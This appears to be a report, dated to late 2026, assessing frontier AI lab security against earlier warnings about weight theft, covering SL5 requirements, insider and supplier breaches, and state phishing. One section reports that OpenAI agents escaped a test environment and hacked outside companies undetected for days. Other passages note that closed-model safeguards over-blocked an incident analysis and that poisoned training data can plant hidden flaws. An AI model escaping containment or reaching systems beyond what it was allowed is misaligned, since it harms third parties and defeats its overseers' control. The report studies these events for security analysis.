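| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Recommended SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | From professional hackers to standard state operations | A recommendation, so there was nothing to verify |
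| Anthropic | May 2025 | ASL-3, with more than 100 controls | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks | Unnamed outside experts reviewed the early design; auditors certified general standards |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | ASL-3 or better, with SL4 only as a recommendation to the industry | No additional attackers promised | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports still in trials |

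OpenAI's row describes its first framework, which was a promise about future models, while Anthropic's row for 2025 describes controls that the company said were in place. None of the developers claimed in these documents that it could withstand a targeted attack by a capable state.

### Working out what SL5 requires

In March 2025 a group of engineers and security strategists founded the SL5 Task Force to work out what a lab would have to build to reach the top security level. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the participants included lab executives, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip makers. A year later the group published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The group thanked OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's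 deputy head of security and a former director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, among others, but cautioned that the people it listed did not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

Under the draft, the lab's most sensitive work stays on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights sit in even more isolated "enclaves", each in a single building, where computers run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Most researchers work outside the enclaves. Each enclave's connection is deliberately slow, so anything too large to send over it must be carried by hand on encrypted drives.

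This would change how a lab trains its models. Developers that spread training over several sites have to keep the copies of the model in step. At 1 megabit per second, each exchange of 2 terabytes would take about six months. A courier who delivers the same amount once a day achieves an average speed of

$$\frac{2\times10^{12}\times 8\ \text{bits}}{86{,}400\ \text{seconds}}\approx 185\ \text{megabits per second}.$$

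That is far better than the cable, but current methods usually exchange data much more often than once a day. The task force acknowledged that spreading training over several sites might not be feasible under its rules. It did not settle whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to justify relaxing those rules.

Current chips are another obstacle because their confidential computing is weaker than the standard requires. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers of such chips do not claim that they can withstand physical tampering. Designing better chips takes years, so a lab has to persuade its suppliers to start long before it needs them.

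Guarding against staff is harder still. The draft divides employees into five grades. For the highest grade, it calls for interviews with the employees and people who know them, followed by close monitoring. The task force called this the closest a private company could come to government clearances, but was unsure whether it would be enough. It was also unsure whether anyone could reliably detect training data that an attacker had poisoned to plant a hidden flaw in a model.

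The isolated network is for training and internal use, so customers could not use a model kept inside it. This is less of a drawback than it would have been in 2022. The task force had in mind a lab close to automating its own research, whose best model would be more valuable for internal research than as a product. Banerjee had said this kind of unreleased model was the one most worth stealing.

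The aim was that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, wanted the United States to move faster. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme to reach SL5 and warned that AI would also make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous.

### Two timetables

Lab security and model capabilities have no common unit of measurement, so it makes little sense to say that one grew twice as fast as the other. We can, however, compare the dates when each advanced.

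When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were, in its words, "essentially chat interfaces". By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and carry out long tasks alone. That month Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence. Anthropic wrote in its security roadmap that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

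Over roughly the same period, protection moved at most one level. Ladish had estimated that most labs were at SL2 to SL3, and Anthropic's ASL-3 resembles SL3 without full coverage of insiders. RAND warned that each further level costs considerably more than the last. It gave five years as an example of how long the measures needed against the strongest attackers could take. Counted from 2024, that would be 2029, close to the task force's target.

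If both timetables held, a lab could spend one to three years with a model that top states badly wanted but without security designed to stop them. Even Anthropic's general security improvements were due only in July 2027, after the earliest date it gave for such a model. This is the clearest evidence that the warnings were right about the lag, because it comes from the plans of a company that took them seriously.

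Both dates are uncertain. An AI company has reasons to expect rapid progress, and "as soon as" gives the earliest date in a range. Capable models might also help labs improve their security faster, as Shlegeris had hoped. In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, which let it add checks without slowing its engineers much. But this is a modest use, and it doesn't shorten the time needed to build a shielded data centre or design a new chip.

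### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic disclosed a good deal about its security, but not enough to establish how well its models were protected. The public version of its roadmap omits details that might help an attacker. The company did not name the experts who reviewed its ASL-3 controls or publish the results of its mock attacks. An auditor found that it had a working system for managing security risks, as certificates such as ISO 27001 require, but this does not show that any particular attacker would fail.

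The standard that outsiders would have to check also kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the ninth version in under three years and the fifth since February. Anthropic published a log of the changes, so readers could at least follow them. In April it had also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The company had said these reports would describe any gap between its own security and what it recommended to the industry.

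Secrecy about defences is reasonable, but a lab could publish the results of realistic attacks by outsiders without revealing how they were done. Such results would need careful reading. Suppose that ten independent attempts to steal a model all fail. If each attempt really had a 26 per cent chance of success, all ten would still fail about one time in twenty, since

$$(1-0.26)^{10}\approx 0.05.$$

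Ten failed mock thefts cannot rule out a fairly high risk at the usual standard of evidence. A hired team would also have far less time and money than the strongest attackers RAND considered. A successful mock theft would have been far more informative, because it would have shown that an attacker weaker than a state could already get in.

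## Recorded thefts and intrusions, tested against the warnings

As of December 2026, no company, court or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. Thieves had taken internal messages, chip designs, login keys and some weights belonging to a cloud company's customers, and outside researchers had got into OpenAI's source code. Most of the known attackers were criminals or acted alone.

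### Messages at OpenAI and documents at Google

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where staff discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Two people familiar with the incident described it to the New York Times, whose report also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 but did not disclose the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government, and the company did not tell the FBI.

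Nobody outside OpenAI could check its belief that the hacker was a private individual. A state hacker would try to look like one, and OpenAI did not ask the agency best placed to tell the difference. But nothing published about the case suggests that a state was involved.

The breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, to warn the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the firing was politically motivated, while OpenAI said his security concerns had not caused it. The breach is at least one incident that supports his claim that labs neglected algorithmic secrets.

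The best documented theft took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined in 2019, began copying confidential files to his personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He took more than 2,000 pages describing Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets in the case concerned the machines that train and run large models, not the weights of any model.

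At roughly 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text come to about 6 megabytes. Sending that much over a connection of 1 megabit per second would have taken 48 seconds, compared with 32 days for GPT-3's weights. Limits on outgoing data can therefore protect weights but do very little to protect documents.

Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, 22 months after the first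 upload. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* had expected money to matter more to AI spies than it had to the spies at Los Alamos, and Ding's business plans fit that expectation.

It is much less clear that Ding was working for a state. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China catch up in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, and the judge had to consider what Ding knew or intended when he was copying the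 files, between May 2022 and April 2023.

In his ruling, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, and gave Ding one day less than a year in prison. The first description ought to worry Google more, because it means a disorganised employee was able to copy files from its infrastructure for a year. The Nautilus Institute's author had found it remarkable how little data attackers got out of that infrastructure.

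The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Unless the department's appeal succeeds, Ding's theft counts as an insider's attempt to get rich. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three related firms. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money, but MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported.

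### Researchers inside OpenAI's code

In 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, used Anthropic's Claude to help them get into OpenAI's internal code repository. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* said the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". The researchers started from OpenAI's public user forum, where one component was about a year behind on a security fix, then exploited a mistake in the system that manages staff logins. They told OpenAI, which closed the gap within 14 hours.

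This is the nearest thing to a successful mock theft on the public record. Three people at a small company have a tiny fraction of an intelligence service's resources. The first weakness they used was one that RAND's lowest security level is meant to remove through regular updates, though in fairness to OpenAI, the forum's supplier had failed to pass on the fix.

The researchers reached code, and the weights could have been much harder to reach. Brundage had suggested that labs accept some leakage of algorithmic secrets and concentrate on protecting the weights. A lab that followed his advice might look secure in the way that matters most and still be open to an attack like Hacktron's. But three people had reached a leading lab's research secrets, which made it hard to claim in 2026 that a state could not.

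The incident is also relevant to the hope that AI will help defenders. Claude helped the intruders, and OpenAI benefited only because the intruders chose to report what they had found.

### Suppliers and an evaluator

Ladish and Heim expected attackers to target the labs' suppliers. In October 2026 several companies that serve AI developers reported break-ins, although the intruders seem mostly to have wanted money.

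Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Early in October, intruders used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. Later that month, other intruders, or perhaps the same ones, reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them. Fireworks attributed the first attack to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Gil reported in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup* that the intruders reached billing records, datasets and incomplete AI models. Inc. Russia also lists model weights among the compromised data.

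Criminals have probably obtained some privately held weights. These belonged to Fireworks' customers, not to a frontier lab. Many were probably modified versions of models that anyone can download, since Fireworks mainly helps developers use open models.

The damage spread in the way Ladish and Heim had described. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks an access key. An intruder obtained the key, used other credentials found with it and published a malicious extension. The 2022 essay had included a developer's malicious browser plugin among its examples.

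Attackers also broke into Railway, a cloud platform for running software, on 20 October. They used a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, to copy some of the company's source code and search for customers' keys to AI services. They or their buyers then ran up about 740,000 dollars in fraudulent charges, according to Inc. Russia. Railway's engineers spent about 26 hours trying to shut them out while the attackers' AI agents looked for new ways in. The essays had associated zero-days with the strongest attackers. If AI agents make such flaws easier to find, a lab can no longer assume that only states will use them against it.

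The essays barely covered this kind of theft, in which the thief uses a model without taking its weights. Someone with a stolen key needs no chips and can sell the access. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Victims find out when the bill arrives, which may be why so many of these cases are public.

In March 2026, thieves stole a key from the testing group METR and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). METR was slow to notice because its own use was always heavy and the key had no spending limit.

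In May, other attackers, whom METR has not publicly identified, made a sustained attempt to access frontier models through METR's systems. METR found no evidence that they had accessed anything non-public. When a lab invites outsiders to examine its models, the outsiders' computers become part of its attack surface.

### Spying on policy researchers

The clearest suspected state operation in the record targeted people who study AI policy. In July 2026, several of them received emails that appeared to come from Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, inviting them to join an advisory committee that did not exist. Anyone who showed interest got a link to a page designed to steal passwords. NDTV Profit's *Chinese Hackers Posed As US AI Experts To Target Policy Researchers* reports that the security firm Proofpoint attributed the emails to a Chinese group it calls TA419, based on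 the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets.

The group seems to have approached fewer than ten people in this campaign. One of them, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre, noticed small inconsistencies and asked others in the field before concluding that the email was fake. In February the hackers had posed as an Anthropic executive and asked an analyst for comments on the military use of Claude, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic*. Proofpoint had no confirmation that any of these attempts succeeded. Beijing regularly denies hacking of this kind.

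Ladish and Heim had been especially tentative about this prediction. TA419 used phishing, which Ladish and Heim had named as a threat to developers, and needed only some research and a plausible email. They were right about the attackers' likely interests, since the targets worked on export controls, regulation and national strategy, and the February email concerned the military.

The AI experts targeted in the July campaign worked for universities, think tanks and law firms, so it would be a mistake to treat the campaign as an attack on a lab, though the title of Greig (2026), *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, might suggest one. Proofpoint thought the hackers wanted to learn about American policymaking, not just to steal technology.

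Chinese intelligence appears to take the models themselves seriously. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. Ladish and Heim had written that the danger to labs depends on what governments believe, and a spy chief who believes the models are this capable has a reason to want them.

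### Copying outputs and catching up

A rival can also learn from a model by asking it questions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reported in September 2026 that 151 million training queries had gone to the Chinese company Alibaba. That is about 2,900 times the 52,000 examples the Stanford team needed to build Alpaca. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, a figure assumed here for illustration, Alibaba would have collected 151 billion tokens, about half as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

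The number of queries suggests that copying through outputs can happen on an industrial scale, though it does not show how much Alibaba's own models improved. An isolated network would not prevent this copying, because customers are supposed to receive the answers, so only a lab's unreleased models are out of reach.

According to the same report, Chinese military researchers had used Claude to write 16 tools for suppressing Taiwan's air defences. They did this without stealing any weights.

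Other developers have also come close to the leaders by publishing models of their own. Perrigo (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that people in the industry widely put open models three to six months behind the best closed ones. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top American models but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

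A short gap changes the arithmetic of theft. In the earlier worked example, a developer planned six months of safety work, and a careless thief began using its model three months before the work was finished. A careless rival that was three months behind and stole nothing would produce exactly the same result:

$$m = 3 + 0 - 6 = -3\ \text{months}.$$

Perfect security would not give a lab in that position enough time. The lab would need a longer lead, faster safety work or an agreement with the rival.

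The figure of three to six months may understate the real lead, because outsiders compare released models and the labs use better ones internally. The queries to Claude also make it uncertain whether the pursuers caught up entirely by honest means. Even so, on this record, a government that wants a strong model has a cheaper option than a billion-dollar theft. Banerjee had expected open rivals that were close behind to make stolen weights less valuable for this reason.

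### AI agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts open models. No employee had directed the attack, and Perrigo reported that nobody at OpenAI knew about it for several days. An OpenAI agent also got into an account at Modal Labs, a cloud company (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*).

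OpenAI later reviewed its records. According to a statement quoted by Zvi in *What Also Happened*, it notified dozens of outside organisations whose security its models might have bypassed or whose services they might have harmed. On 20 September, its most advanced model escaped from a test environment again, and OpenAI paused the model.

The warnings of 2020 to 2023 also covered the danger of AI systems escaping. Ladish and Heim warned against relying on a container to hold a code-writing model and recommended Gwern's story of an escape, but their main argument concerned human intruders. By 2026 the public record contained several confirmed cases of AI systems escaping, but no confirmed case of a state breaking in to take model weights.

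The agents' known targets were outside OpenAI, and these accounts do not describe them copying their own weights. The incidents are still relevant to theft, because a lab relies on controlling outgoing connections both to contain a model and to stop a spy from sending its weights out. OpenAI may have guarded the weights better than the test environment. Its slowness in detecting the attack is harder to excuse, because the agents were running on its own machines, where it could examine everything they did, and a foreign intelligence service would try harder to hide.

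Hugging Face's investigation also gave supporters of open weights a good example. Safeguards on closed models, including Claude, misclassified the company's analysis of the attack as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open models.

### What the silence is worth

Public cases suggest that a theft of model weights might not come to light quickly, so the absence of a confirmed one is only limited reassurance. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI about 15 months after the staff did. Ding was indicted 22 months after his first upload. Peter Williams, who worked for an American defence contractor, stole eight zero-day exploits between 2022 and 2025, according to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The public did not hear about Ted Hall for half a century.

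These are only a few cases, and none involved a state hacking an AI lab. They are also biased towards short delays, because the list cannot include thefts that are still secret.

A rough estimate is possible all the same. Suppose that a theft has an even chance of becoming public within two years, so that the chance after $t$ years is $1-2^{-t/2}$. Suppose also that a state stole a frontier model's weights at some time from 2024 to 2026, with each year equally likely. By the end of 2026 the theft would on average be half a year, a year and a half, or two and a half years old, and the chance that the public would know of it is about

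$$\frac{0.16+0.41+0.58}{3}\approx 38\%.$$

If half of all such thefts never come out, the chance falls to 19 per cent. Now take someone who thought, before looking at the record, that there was a 30 per cent chance of such a theft. Having found no report of one, that person should believe

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.81}{0.3\times 0.81+0.7}\approx 26\%.$$

The lack of public reports of theft has lowered the estimate by four percentage points. It would have fallen to 10 per cent if a theft had about a 74 per cent chance of being public by now. A theft in the second half of 2026, when there was most to steal, has about an 8 per cent chance of being public by now, even if every theft eventually becomes public.

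Both the thief and the victim have reasons to keep a theft quiet. A state would face the diplomatic cost and the tighter security that Banerjee described if the theft became known. A company that reports the loss embarrasses itself and may alarm its customers, and OpenAI's behaviour in 2023 shows that a company may decide not to report it. Banerjee suggested that a developer could detect a theft by training its model to respond to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on any suspicious model that appeared. This would catch a thief who sold access to the public, but not a government that used the model in its own laboratories.

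The two-year figure may be too pessimistic for a theft that American intelligence would be looking for. The American government had strong reasons to publicise a Chinese theft, and it pursued Ding and his alleged backers energetically. Proofpoint took no more than three months to disclose a campaign against fewer than ten people. But intelligence agencies also keep quiet to protect their sources, as they did with Hall.

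It is also possible that no state tried very hard. In June 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. If foreign governments agreed, the lack of reported thefts in the early years does not show whether the labs' defences could have stopped them.

### The predictions one by one

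The verdicts below concern what was public by December 2026.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| States will target frontier labs | Plausible but unconfirmed | Chinese intelligence has a motive; no state intrusion at a lab is public |
| Models will become useful to states | Correct | Chinese military researchers used Claude |
| Attackers will go through suppliers | Correct for criminals, unconfirmed for states | Fireworks and Railway |
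| States will spy on governance researchers | Very probably correct | TA419's fake emails |
| Simple attacks will succeed | Correct | Misused credentials at Fireworks and METR; a missing update on OpenAI's forum |
| Insiders will matter | Correct for research secrets | Ding copied files for almost a year |
| Ordinary security will not stop a state | Likely for research secrets, untested for weights | Three researchers reached OpenAI's code |
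| Labs will publish less | Correct for some labs | OpenAI and Anthropic locked down their work; Moonshot and others publish weights |
| Stolen weights will decide races | Untested | No known theft; rivals followed within months |

The first verdict is cautious because Ladish and Heim's claim was about what states would do to labs, and none of the best candidates is an established case of a state attacking one. Nobody has tied the 2023 hacker to a government, a judge found too little evidence that Ding knew he was helping one, and METR's attackers in May remain unidentified. The verdict may still seem too cautious, since China's spies had been stealing American military technology for years and the labs now make something their chief considers dangerous.

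Ladish predicted in 2022 that the leading labs would grow more cautious about publishing. By mid-2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting access to their technical work, but the field as a whole did not follow. In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed a letter urging the American government not to prohibit open weights. Google and OpenAI signed after it was first published, so a lab that protects its own best models may still support the right of others to release theirs.

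The prediction about races had the highest stakes and is the hardest to test. A state that stole a model and used it for its own research would not have to show the stolen model to anyone, so outsiders would see only that the country's later models had improved quickly. Chinese models did improve quickly. Beijing credits long investment in basic research, but distillation or an undiscovered theft would look much the same from outside.
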